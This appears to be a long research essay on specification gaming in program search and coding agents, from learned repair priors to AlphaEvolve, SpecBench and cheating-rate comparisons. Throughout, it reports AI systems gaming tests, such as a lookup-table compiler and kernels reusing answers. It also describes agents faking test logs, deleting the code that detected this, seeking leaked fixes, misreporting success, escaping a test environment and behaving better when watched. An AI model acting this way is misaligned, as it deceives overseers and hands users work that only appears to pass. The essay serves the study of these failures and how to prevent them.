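The competing system, Prophet, uses a prior learned from human patches. It generates the same candidates as SPR, an earlier system. Both can tighten or loosen a condition, put a new condition in front of a statement, initialise memory, or replace one value with another. They differ only in the order they test the candidates, which matters because a user is likely to take the first patch that passes.

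SPR follows rules that its designers wrote by hand, such as trying changes to existing conditions before anything else. Prophet learned its order from 777 patches that programmers had written for eight open-source projects. It ranks each candidate by the score

(1 − β)^r × e^(φ·θ)

Here r is the position of the edited line in a list ordered from most to least suspicious, and β controls how quickly the score falls along that list. φ records which of about 3,500 features the patch has, and θ gives each feature a weight. Training chooses the weights that make the human patches as probable as possible. Each feature present multiplies the score by a fixed factor, which is above 1 if the feature is typical of human patches and below 1 if it is rare in them. Checking a value that nearby code passes to a function raises the score. Inserting a return before a later assignment lowers it, which is why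 Prophet ranked the wrong PHP patch below the correct one.

Long and Rinard tested Prophet on 69 of the 105 defects, because the other 36 were deliberate changes to what a program does. When a test program was also one of the eight projects, they left its patches out of the training. The search space contained a correct patch for 19 of the 69 defects. The table shows how many of them each ordering repaired within 12 hours.

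| Order of testing | Found a correct patch | First passing patch was correct |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 14 | 7 |
| Most suspicious lines first | 15 | 8 |
| SPR's hand-written rules | 16 | 11 |
| Prophet, ignoring how patches use variables | 18 | 10 |
| Prophet | 18 | 15 |

This is close to a controlled test of a human prior, since the candidates and the tests are the same in every row. With the learned order, the first passing patch was correct about twice as often as with a random order, though the random order was run only once. Prophet's advantage over SPR's rules is less certain. It did better on four defects and worse on none, but if the two orders were equally good, all four differences would still favour the same system one time in eight.

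The prior's effect also depends on what it captures. Prophet did slightly worse than SPR without the features that describe how a patch uses variables. It could still favour the kinds of edit that people make, such as adding a condition, but it often couldn't identify which variable the condition should check.

For one defect in libtiff, the search space held about 296,000 candidate patches, only one of them correct. Prophet found 1,423 patches that passed the tests, and its prior ranked the correct one first. Since a patch either passes or fails, all 1,423 had the same proxy score, so the prior only had to break a tie and never had to outweigh a higher score for an exploit. A prior that only breaks ties would not change the behavior of an agent like the CoastRunners boat, which scores more by circling than by finishing.

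Prophet still returned many wrong patches. It found at least one passing patch for 39 of the 69 defects, but the first passing patch was wrong for 24 of those 39. In 20 of those 24 cases, the search space contained no correct patch, so no ranking could have helped. Prophet ranks the candidates but accepts any that pass, so it offers a wrong patch when it would be better to offer none.

Adding more kinds of patch to the search space can reduce the number of defects repaired. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) tested 16 versions of the space. The larger versions raised the number of defects with a correct patch in the space from 19 to 24, but SPR and Prophet often repaired fewer defects. They had more candidates to test in the same time, and they found more wrong patches that passed the tests before they reached a correct one.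 For most of the programs, patches that passed were hundreds to a thousand times as common as correct ones. A designer who enlarges a language to express the intended solution may therefore also need a better prior or better tests.

PHP was the exception, with only tens of passing patches for each correct one. The benchmark also lists far more tests for PHP (8,471) than for any of the other seven programs (12 to 773 each). The next table splits the earlier results into PHP and the other programs. It shows how often the first passing patch was correct, among defects with at least one passing patch.

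| System | PHP | The other seven programs |
|---|---|---|
| SPR | 9 of 16 | 2 of 22 |
| Prophet | 10 of 17 | 5 of 22 |

SPR did better on PHP than Prophet did on the other programs, so the difference in tests may matter more than the difference between the two rankings. But the programs differ in other ways too, and PHP's bugs may be easier to repair with these kinds of patches. The learned prior helped more where there were fewer tests, although the gain there is only three defects.

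### Templates taken from human patches

Human patches can also determine which candidates a repair system can generate. PAR, an earlier system, applies a small set of templates that its developers wrote after studying programmers' patches, such as one that adds a check that a pointer isn't empty. PAR is therefore well suited to testing whether a language built from human patches leads to fewer wrong patches, but its published evaluation can't settle the question.

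According to Long and Rinard, the software researcher Monperrus found that two of the templates accounted for most of PAR's repairs on its benchmark. PAR's success may therefore depend on how many bugs of those two kinds the benchmark contained. Long and Rinard also report that they repeatedly asked PAR's developers for the patches over 11 months without receiving them. Qi and colleagues left PAR out of their analysis for the same reason. GenProg's reported total fell from 55 repairs to 2 once outsiders could inspect its patches, so a count of accepted patches is poor evidence that PAR's patches were correct.

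All of these repair experiments are about a decade old, and 777 patches are a tiny human prior compared with what a modern language model learns from. But a much richer prior hasn't eliminated the problem. Dharna and colleagues note that language models can write complex code that passes its tests but contains subtle security flaws, much like the libtiff patches. This doesn't show how often such failures happen. Coding agents also have many more ways to game their tests than a system that edits one line.

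### A human prior over keypresses

A search over actions can also start from human examples. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to play Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft them into tools. The network takes the screen as input and controls the mouse and keyboard 20 times a second.

The researchers wanted to train a policy to imitate online videos of people playing, but those videos don't record which keys the players pressed. They therefore paid people to play while software recorded their actions, and used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train a separate network that infers actions from video. That network labelled about 70,000 hours of online play with actions. The policy then learned to predict each action from what had appeared on the screen so far.

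Reinforcement learning then rewarded agents for obtaining the items that lead to a diamond pickaxe. A crafting table and a wooden pickaxe were worth 1 point each, an iron pickaxe 4 and a diamond pickaxe 8. One agent started from the broad model, which had imitated all the videos. Another started from an early-game model, which was the broad model trained further on videos whose descriptions contained phrases such as "new world". These videos mostly show the first minutes of a game, when players make basic tools.

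Dharna and colleagues report that the agent that started from the broad model found an exploit. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory before the ingredients move into place, the item appears in the inventory without being crafted. The player can't use the item, but the reward function counted it, so the agent learned to collect rewards for items it had never made. The agent that started from the early-game model did not learn this exploit.

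Both agents had a strong human prior and searched over the same actions for the same reward, so the presence of human data alone can't explain the difference. The researchers hypothesize that the early-game model was more likely to craft items properly from the start. Their reward figures make this plausible. A phantom crafting table earns 1 point and leads to no further reward. A real one earns the same point and lets the agent make a wooden pickaxe, mine stone, and make a stone pickaxe and a furnace, which are worth another 4 points in total. Honest crafting therefore earns more than the exploit once an agent can carry out those steps, but an agent that rarely completes them gets little beyond the first point, which the exploit provides more easily.

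On this account, the human examples helped by making the honest route reachable, and the reward then reinforced it. The same examples would offer less protection where the exploit yields more reward than the honest route even for a skilled agent. Human examples may also have made the exploit reachable. An agent that started from random weights received almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably, whereas an agent trained on human play already had some skill with menus and recipes.

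The evidence for the hypothesis is thin. Baker and colleagues ran each training condition once, and their description of the reinforcement learning doesn't mention phantom items. Their paper also conflicts with the later one by Dharna and colleagues on how far the broad-model agent got. Dharna and colleagues say that the agent didn't even learn what it needed to make a pickaxe. Baker and colleagues say that it learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, reached a reward of about 13 compared with 25 for the early-game agent, and got stuck at smelting iron. Mining iron ore in Minecraft requires a real stone pickaxe, so the two papers may describe different training runs. Jeff Clune co-wrote both, so the phantom items are unlikely to be a misunderstanding by outsiders.

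A direct test would correct the reward function so that phantom items earn nothing, then retrain both agents several times each. If the broad-model agent caught up, the exploit had been limiting its progress. If it still stalled, it lacked the skills to continue.

### When human knowledge leads to a new exploit

Knowledge taken from people can also make a search better at finding exploits. Dharna and colleagues describe Motif, a system that Klissarov and others built to play NetHack. Klissarov's team trained a second network on a language model's judgements of what looks like progress in the game, then used that network to reward the agent. One task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down in the dungeon. The agent succeeded in 40 percent of games, far more than earlier methods.

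The agent rarely needed to go below the first level. It stayed there, killed a monster called a yellow mold and ate it, which made its character hallucinate. Hallucination makes every monster keep changing its appearance, so eventually one beside the agent looked like the Oracle, and the code that checked for success counted it as the Oracle.

Earlier algorithms had not found this exploit. The researchers speculated that the language model's guidance made the search capable enough to reach rarer parts of the game. The guidance entered through the reward, so it did not favour human-like policies the way imitation does. Still, a designer who adds human knowledge to make a search more efficient should expect it to reach some exploits sooner too.

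### Short programs and human concepts

*Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) tests whether neural networks can learn human ideas of simplicity from programs and written descriptions. The experiments used patterns of red and white squares on a four-by-four grid.

The researchers collected patterns that people find natural by hiding one square at a time and asking participants to guess its colour as if a very simple rule had generated the pattern. Each answer became part of the pattern that the next participant saw. After many rounds, the patterns reflected what people expect of a simple rule. The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict a hidden square from the others and used it to generate a set of control patterns. These had similar statistics, such as the number of red squares, but often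 lacked the lines and shapes that people favour.

A neural agent had to uncover the red squares on a covered grid while uncovering as few white ones as possible. People did better on the human patterns than on the control patterns, but the agent did better on the control patterns. Training it only on human patterns had not been enough to give it a human bias.

The researchers next trained agents to predict a description of the hidden pattern while they played. Some descriptions were sentences written by people, and others came from a template that listed the position of every red square. The remaining two kinds came from programs that draw the pattern by moving a pen. One set of programs used only basic commands such as "move" and "left". The other could also use a library of routines, which a system called DreamCoder had built by finding pieces of code that recur across programs.

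| What the agent learned to predict | Patterns on which it did better |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | Control |
| The pattern itself, square by square | No significant difference |
| Template sentences | Control |
| Human sentences | Human |
| Programs with basic commands | No significant difference |
| Programs with a learned library | Human |

Programs had a clear effect only when they came with a library of larger concepts. Agents that learned from basic programs showed an effect in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. Patterns that people described briefly also had short programs when the library was available, but without it the researchers found no significant relationship between description length and program length.

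Preferring short programs in a bare language doesn't necessarily mean preferring programs that people find simple. A learned library might automatically add helpful primitives, like "toCheckpoint" in the toy boat race, if the example programs often do the intended thing. But if the examples often circle through targets, the library will also shorten programs for circling.

Kumar and colleagues did not study specification gaming. Their task has no gap between a proxy and a true objective, and an agent with human-like expectations about patterns could still exploit a faulty reward. Their agents remained neural networks that learned a human bias from programs without acting through them, so a designer may be able to get some of the benefit of a readable language without requiring the policy to be written in it.

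### How closely the examples must match the task

Prophet learned weights from human patches to projects other than the one under repair, and these weights roughly doubled the number of defects for which the first passing patch was correct. All the projects were open-source Linux programs written in the same language and run from the command line. Long and Rinard leave open whether the approach works across more varied software.

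The human examples also need to have the same purpose as the task. One of the 36 changes that weren't really bugs removed support for dates with two-digit years. The right patch deletes the code that handles them, and GenProg and Kali both found it. Prophet's search space also included the patch, but Prophet ranked it low because programmers who fix bugs seldom only remove code. The same preference had helped Prophet avoid thousands of wrong deletions elsewhere.

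Human examples can contain shortcuts. Qi and colleagues found that some automatically generated patches avoided crashes by never releasing memory, which can make a program's memory use keep growing. They note that programmers often work around difficult memory bugs in the same way. A prior learned from those programmers' fixes would raise the probability of the workaround, which would pass the tests.

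Before optimising anything, a designer can sample from the prior and count how often the intended behaviour and any known exploits appear. Baker and colleagues' broad model made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, while the people they hired made 5.44. Extra training on early-game videos multiplied the model's rate by 2.5. Training instead on recordings of people building a house multiplied it by 213, so the house-building model seems a much better starting point for learning to craft.

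In a preliminary comparison, the house-building model learned faster at first, but after about 800,000 games the early-game model had overtaken it and was showing signs of smelting iron, which people building houses had no need to demonstrate. Counting one early skill can show that a prior is too weak to get started, but it gives little information about later steps, where the agent may still find an exploit easier than the task.

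## Language models that search by writing code

When a language model writes the programs in a search, the candidates are readable and the search has the strongest human prior available. If these two properties were enough to prevent specification gaming, such searches would rarely produce exploits.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, evolves programs much as genetic programming does, except that a language model makes the changes. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied it to 67 mathematical problems, many of which ask for an object, such as a graph or an arrangement of points, that scores as high as possible on some measure. The loop works like this:

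1. A person supplies a few simple programs and an evaluator, which is code that runs a program and gives it a score.
2. The system picks some of the higher-scoring programs and shows them to the language model, along with any advice from the user.
3. The model writes new versions of them.
4. The evaluator scores the new programs, and the better ones become starting points for the next round.

In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find a graph with 50 points and as many connecting lines as possible, but no triangles or loops of four lines. An ordinary search would add and remove lines one at a time. AlphaEvolve can instead look for a program that draws the graph. The best graph has a short description as code, while many mediocre ones probably don't, so Georgiev and colleagues suggest that searching among programs might act as "a powerful prior for simplicity and structure".

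When they only wanted a good object and didn't need to understand how the program made it, they used a different set-up called search mode. Each program in this mode runs its own search within a fixed time limit, such as 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. A single call to the language model can start a search through millions of objects.

Search mode loses many of the possible benefits of a readable language and a human prior. Georgiev and colleagues say that the evolved programs are hard to interpret. The scored object comes from a numerical search inside the program, which need not favour simple or human-looking objects. This inner search can find a gap in the evaluator even if the language model never wrote an exploit.

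### Gaps in the mathematical verifiers

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up. Some evaluators relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models, and others checked a condition at only a limited number of points, although it had to hold everywhere.

As an example of the second kind of loophole, suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative, and the verifier checks it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function x(x − 0.1) passes because it is zero at 0 and 0.1 and positive at every later point, but it is negative between 0 and 0.1. If negative values help the score, the search will produce functions that are negative between the points the verifier checks.

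Checking more points makes the hidden dips narrower but doesn't rule them out. A stricter verifier can use a limit on the slope. If the function changes by at most L per unit and the checked points are h apart, every point lies within h/2 of a checked one, so the function can fall at most Lh/2 below a checked value. Requiring a value of at least Lh/2 at every checked point therefore ensures that accepted functions are never negative. This also rejects some valid functions, so the search may end with a slightly lower score.

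Terence Tao, one of the paper's co-authors, described similar exploits and repairs on his blog in November 2025. One problem asked for a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four others, and the verifier treated distances as equal if they matched to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost the same place, so the differences between distances were too small for the verifier to detect. Tao recommended exact arithmetic, or worst-case bounds where exact arithmetic isn't possible.

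The team used a worst-case bound for the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. A solution lists the sofa's position at a series of moments, and a verifier that checked only those moments would accept a sofa that cut through the wall between them. Their verifier counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. With that scoring, AlphaEvolve rediscovered the best known sofa.

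A proof can remove the gap altogether. For one construction that had to work for infinitely many prime numbers, a second AI system wrote a proof and a third converted it into a computer-checkable form. For a harder version of the same problem, the third system could not do this, and the mathematicians checked the proof by hand.

The researchers made all of these repairs to the verifier and left the programming language and the model's prior unchanged. Neither would have been an obvious place to block a polygon with bunched-up corners, because such a polygon is an ordinary list of coordinates.

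### Programs that reached the evaluator

Other exploits depended on what the programs could access. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced *The AI CUDA Engineer*, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The company reported that many ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Outside users reran some of them and found one that was slower than the original. The evaluation had left the correct answer from a reference run in memory, and the kernel's output reused that memory, so it passed without doing the computation. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had bypassed the correctness check, and the company tightened its evaluation.

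The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code while its underlying language model stays fixed. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20 to 50 percent. But the agent sometimes wrote a fake log of running its tests, then took the log as evidence that the tests had passed.

The researchers next asked the system to fix this problem, and scored its attempts with a function that checked for special markers in the agent's output. One version got a perfect score by removing the code that produced the markers, despite an instruction to leave it alone. The agent could still produce fake logs, but the scoring function could no longer detect them.

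As with Gallego's game-playing policies, these exploits depended on what the code could access. A kernel that couldn't read leftover memory would have had to compute its answer, and an agent that couldn't edit its own logging couldn't have removed the markers.

### Exploits that spread from one program to the next

An evolutionary loop also shows the model the most successful programs so far. If one of those is an exploit, the model may imitate it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this kind of exposure in 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions, and Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. The share of agents that cheated was 33 percent when the record was empty and 94 percent when it contained an accepted cheat.

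Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. The effect also carried over to new problems with an empty record. There, 70 percent of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32 percent if they had seen an empty record.

Vaid's agents worked as a team and didn't evolve a pool of programs, so these rates may not hold for a system like AlphaEvolve. Still, if someone finds an exploit in such a pool, deleting it and its descendants would be better than lowering its score, because the model could still read it if it stayed in the pool.

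### Visible tests and held-out tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how common gaming is, which single cases can't show. It used 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. For each task, an agent gets a written specification and an average of 59 visible tests. It writes code, runs the tests and revises. The researchers then run an average of 93 held-out tests that the agent never sees.

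Each visible test checks one feature, while the held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for instance, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, and a held-out test may need all three in one query. The specification already requires the combinations to work, and a reference program passes both sets. The measure of gaming is

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

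The table shows three of the programs that agents wrote.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler that looks up stored answers (2,900 lines) | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Genuine compiler (7,900 lines) | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Database with separate code for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 points |

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote both compilers in the same run, in which its task was to write a compiler for C. It first wrote a genuine one. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a table, and wrote a program that recognises each test and returns the stored output. The search kept the lookup table because it passed more visible tests than the genuine compiler.

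Anyone who opened the file could see what the lookup table does. The table is less than half as long as the genuine compiler, so a preference for short programs would also have chosen it. More tests could reverse that, because a lookup table grows with every test while a real compiler doesn't have to. If each test takes up about the same space, the table would have been the longer program with about three times as many visible tests.

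That run used AIDE, a search method that keeps a tree of programs and usually extends the one with the highest visible score. Zhao and colleagues also tested two simpler strategies. Linear search revises a single program repeatedly and returns the last version. Autoresearch does the same but returns the version with the highest visible score.

No strategy was consistently safest. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, had gaps of about 43 to 48 points with all three strategies. Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch and its best held-out score with AIDE. But OpenCode, an open-source agent that ran several other models, had its largest gap with AIDE. Three of the paper's four authors helped create AIDE, so they had little reason to exaggerate its failures. Searching longer didn't remove the gap, and the worst gaps often grew.

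The length of the reference program made a larger difference. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and reached 100 points for those over 25,000. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in length, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues suggest that possible interactions between features multiply much faster than tests for individual features.

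Much of the gap probably comes from ordinary incompetence. When Zhao and colleagues read a sample of the programs, they rarely found deliberate exploits like the lookup table. Failures like the database's were far more common, and they don't regard those as deliberate. Weaker models also had larger gaps, the opposite of what Pan and colleagues found in traffic control, where larger networks gamed more. A weak coding model may only be able to reach a high visible score with code that handles each test separately, while a strong one can often reach it legitimately.

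Adding visible tests that combine features cut the gap from 35 to 9 points on the database task, but raised it by 25 points on the compiler task because the agent struggled to satisfy all the tests at once. Better tests helped most where the agent could do the job but had no signal to do so.

### Looking for someone else's fix

A coding agent can also find an existing solution instead of writing one. Many training tasks come from real projects. The task creators take an old copy of the code, describe a bug that someone later fixed, and reward the agent for passing the tests that came with the fix. If the copy contains later versions of the project, the agent can look up the fix there.

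In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard tasks from Linux, the video library FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM, three times each. Gui had removed the later versions and blocked the network, so there was no fix to find, but nearly all the models looked for one. They usually tried to solve the task honestly first. When they got stuck, they searched the project's history, then the raw storage behind it, and then the rest of the disk.

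MiniMax M3.1 Flash looked for an answer in nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks, and Kimi K2.7 Code did so in none. Kimi did inspect installed packages for a task about a faulty build, but Gui accepts that as normal work. Gui also accepts the only suspicious pattern from Claude Opus 4.8 as normal work. Gui didn't test any GPT models.

Some of the counts may include innocent behavior. Gui's list of suspicious commands includes listing the system's libraries and header files, which a programmer might do for many reasons. Other cases leave little doubt that the model was looking for the answer. While working on a Linux bug, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that benchmarks often copy a project at an earlier point and that the fix might still be available, then searched for it.

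### The newest models

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported on 6 December that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were much less likely to cheat. This matches the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan had launched five days earlier. The tracker's test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios.

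Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, technically reaching a goal while defeating its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives figures for several more models.

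| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Results were much worse a few months earlier. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of them wouldn't admit to cheating when asked. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment that same month and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

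These tests used different tasks, so their numbers don't measure a trend. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* compares two of the company's models directly and states that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as getting around controls. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* replies that the biggest improvements were in areas related to the Hugging Face incident and that behaviour in more realistic environments was still comparable.

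Part of the improvement may come from models behaving better when they know someone is testing them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an environment that tempts them to take a shortcut, with and without a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
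|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated less in both conditions, so the improvement isn't only an effect of being tested. But measuring the improvement only with the line would make it look far larger than it is without it. The post presents its results as tentative, and they come from one environment.

Gray Swan's rates also don't carry over to other tests. In peralice's wider set of environments, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent, although Gray Swan gives them the same score. Severe cases seem to be less common in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2 percent. One agent said it had converted all the tests after deleting one it couldn't convert.

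### A clearer rule in a chess test

It is sometimes unclear from the instructions what counts as cheating. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model plays chess against a strong program. According to the prompt, the model is "being evaluated on your ability to play chess" and only a win scores. A chess engine is available on the same computer. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs, won 19 games and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report.

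Hoang thought a model trained to use tools might reasonably count them as part of its ability, so the next version of the prompt linked to a short definition of "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge, understanding and reasoning. It didn't mention engines or forbid anything. Astra read the definition at the start of all five runs, never used the engine, and lost every game.

Five runs are too few to rule out a true rate of engine use as high as about 45 percent. But Hoang also tried shorter changes. Replacing "your ability" with "your own reasoning" cut engine use to 1 run in 10, and three other short definitions cut it to none in 10. Hoang picked these wordings from 41 candidates and then retested them in fresh runs, so luck in the first round can't explain the low rates.

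Since a loss scores nothing, Astra gave up a nearly certain reward once the instructions were clear. This fits better with a model that interprets ambiguous instructions in the most rewarding way than with one that pursues the score regardless of what the user wants.

Clear wording hasn't always prevented gaming. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models that exploited bugs in scoring code but disavowed such strategies when evaluators asked about them, so they apparently knew users wouldn't approve. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) includes a test in which the gaming rate was 80 percent with the original prompt and 95 percent with a request to use only methods the designer likely intended. The request didn't specify those methods, whereas Hoang's definition specifies what the test measures.

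In a comment on Hoang's post, Brendan Long objects that a user can't try every phrasing and keep the one that works, because the user has to know beforehand that the model will do what they meant. A definition also might stop a language model from writing an exploit on purpose, but the numerical search inside one of AlphaEvolve's programs doesn't take the definition as input, so it would still find the gap between two checked points.

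### Human shortcuts or reinforcement learning?

There are two plausible reasons why such a strong human prior doesn't prevent gaming. People's code and habits contain shortcuts, so a model that imitates people may imitate those too. Alternatively, the model may behave fairly honestly after learning from text, and the reinforcement learning that developers then apply may have made it less honest.

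Some of the behaviour looks human. In one of Gui's runs, GLM 5.3 Flash recalled that FFmpeg's developers had later fixed the bug and tried to download the fixed version. This would be sensible for a programmer maintaining an old copy of FFmpeg, and it is cheating only because the task is a test. Programmers also work around difficult bugs, as Qi and colleagues noted of memory errors. Writing a lookup-table compiler is harder to see as a common human habit.

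Models can learn specification gaming from examples alone, without reinforcement learning. In *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, researchers trained models to imitate examples of minor gaming. Gaming on tasks where it would do serious harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. But the training examples were artificial and all showed gaming, so the experiment doesn't show that occasional shortcuts in ordinary code have the same effect.

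The most direct evidence on the effect of reinforcement learning comes from comparing models before and after it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something unintended. In one, a programming problem includes a test that expects a wrong answer, and a model games the task if it writes code that passes every test. In another, the file describing the task is empty, and a model games the task if it invents an answer in the right format.

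The study compared four pairs of models, each consisting of a model before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the trained model gamed more, by 32 to 170 percent. The rate roughly quadrupled on average in the coding settings and rose by 43 percent elsewhere. The training had included many coding problems, so the increase was largest where the models had practiced most.

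The smallest increase came from the OLMo pair, whose first model had already learned to imitate the written reasoning of two other models trained by reinforcement learning. That first model may have picked up some of their gaming. If so, the two explanations will become harder to separate as a larger share of training text comes from other models.

Some of the increase reflects greater ability, since Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models often couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them. The earlier models also don't represent a pure human prior, since they had been through other training, and they already gamed some of the tasks. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues cite a benchmark on which the exploit rate was only 0.6 percent before reinforcement learning raised it to 13.9 percent.

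If the prior were mainly responsible, models that game more before reinforcement learning should also start gaming frequently sooner during training. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) tested this in 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes, recording the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts were exploits. Models that gamed more at the start didn't always reach that point sooner. The same model could reach it at very different times depending on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of attempts per problem. Reordering the same problems delayed it by 96.6 percent.

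In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) sent the weight changes from detected exploits into a separate set of parameters during reinforcement learning, then removed those parameters afterwards. This could prevent gaming, including kinds that the detector had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. Much of the gaming in these models therefore came from what reinforcement learning had added. Both this study and SimHack used small models, which may differ from the largest ones.

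Together, these results make reinforcement learning the better explanation for the high gaming rates of many coding agents. But reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to high gaming rates. The GPT-6.2 and Claude models at the top of Gray Swan's ranking were also trained with it, so what the training rewards seems to matter more than whether a developer uses reinforcement learning.

The search itself can also make gaming more likely, which neither explanation covers. In the compiler run, one model wrote both the genuine compiler and the lookup table, and AIDE chose the lookup table. Even a model that rarely games can produce an exploit if the search samples enough programs from it. Gray Swan found a rate of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. If each new program independently had that chance of being an exploit, 100 programs would include at least one exploit 55 percent of the time, and 1,000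 programs almost always would. AlphaEvolve typically samples thousands. If an exploit scores higher than the legitimate programs, the search will keep it.

An experiment could separate all three causes by running the same evolutionary search twice, once with a model trained only to predict human text and once with the same model after reinforcement learning. It would count exploits in the first programs each model writes and in the final winners. Exploits in the text-only model's first programs would point to the human prior. If exploits appeared only in the first programs of the reinforcement-trained model, reinforcement learning would be the cause. If neither model's first programs contained exploits but the winners did, the search would have selected them.

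## Limiting how far the search departs from the prior

Suppose a prior gives one exploit a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the exploit outscores every other candidate. Best-of-N search draws N candidates from the prior and keeps the highest scorer, so it returns the exploit if at least one of the draws is the exploit. The probability of this is 1 − 0.9999ᴺ.

| Candidates drawn | Chance that the exploit wins |
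|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | 99.995% |

If a designer makes the exploit half as likely, a search twice as long cancels the improvement.

### When more search stops helping

More search does less damage when an exploit only matches the intended solution's score. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied systems that have a language model rewrite code until it passes unit tests. If 20 percent of drafts are correct and another 5 percent are wrong but pass, allowing more drafts makes it more likely that one passes, but the first to pass is still correct 80 percent of the time. They found that the best number of attempts was often below 10 once they accounted for the harm of accepting wrong answers.

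Searches over actions have the same problem. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a neural policy propose N short action sequences for a simulated robot arm, then picked one using a second simulator that contained deliberate errors. They rescored each chosen sequence without the errors. When the robot had to place a frying pan, increasing N from 5 to 75 raised the predicted score of the chosen sequences from 0.119 to 0.196, but their score without the errors fell from 0.004 to −0.001.

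They chose that task because it shows the effect clearly. Over all 60 cases, searching with a flawed score was still better than not searching. Going from 1 candidate to 75 raised the rate of safe completion from 43.8 to 47.0 percent, about half the gain from an error-free simulator. But filtering out actions that the simulator predicted to be unsafe didn't solve the problem. When the simulator had position errors, the search picked an unsafe action that was predicted to be safe in 95 decisions with 5 candidates and in 161 with 75.

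*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "hacking threshold", the point past which more optimisation no longer raises the true reward. A designer who can measure the true reward could stop the search there, but otherwise needs a limit that holds however long the search runs.

### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents such a limit, Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which ranks the candidates in a base distribution by their proxy score and draws one at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might be the actions a person would take, weighted by how likely each one is.

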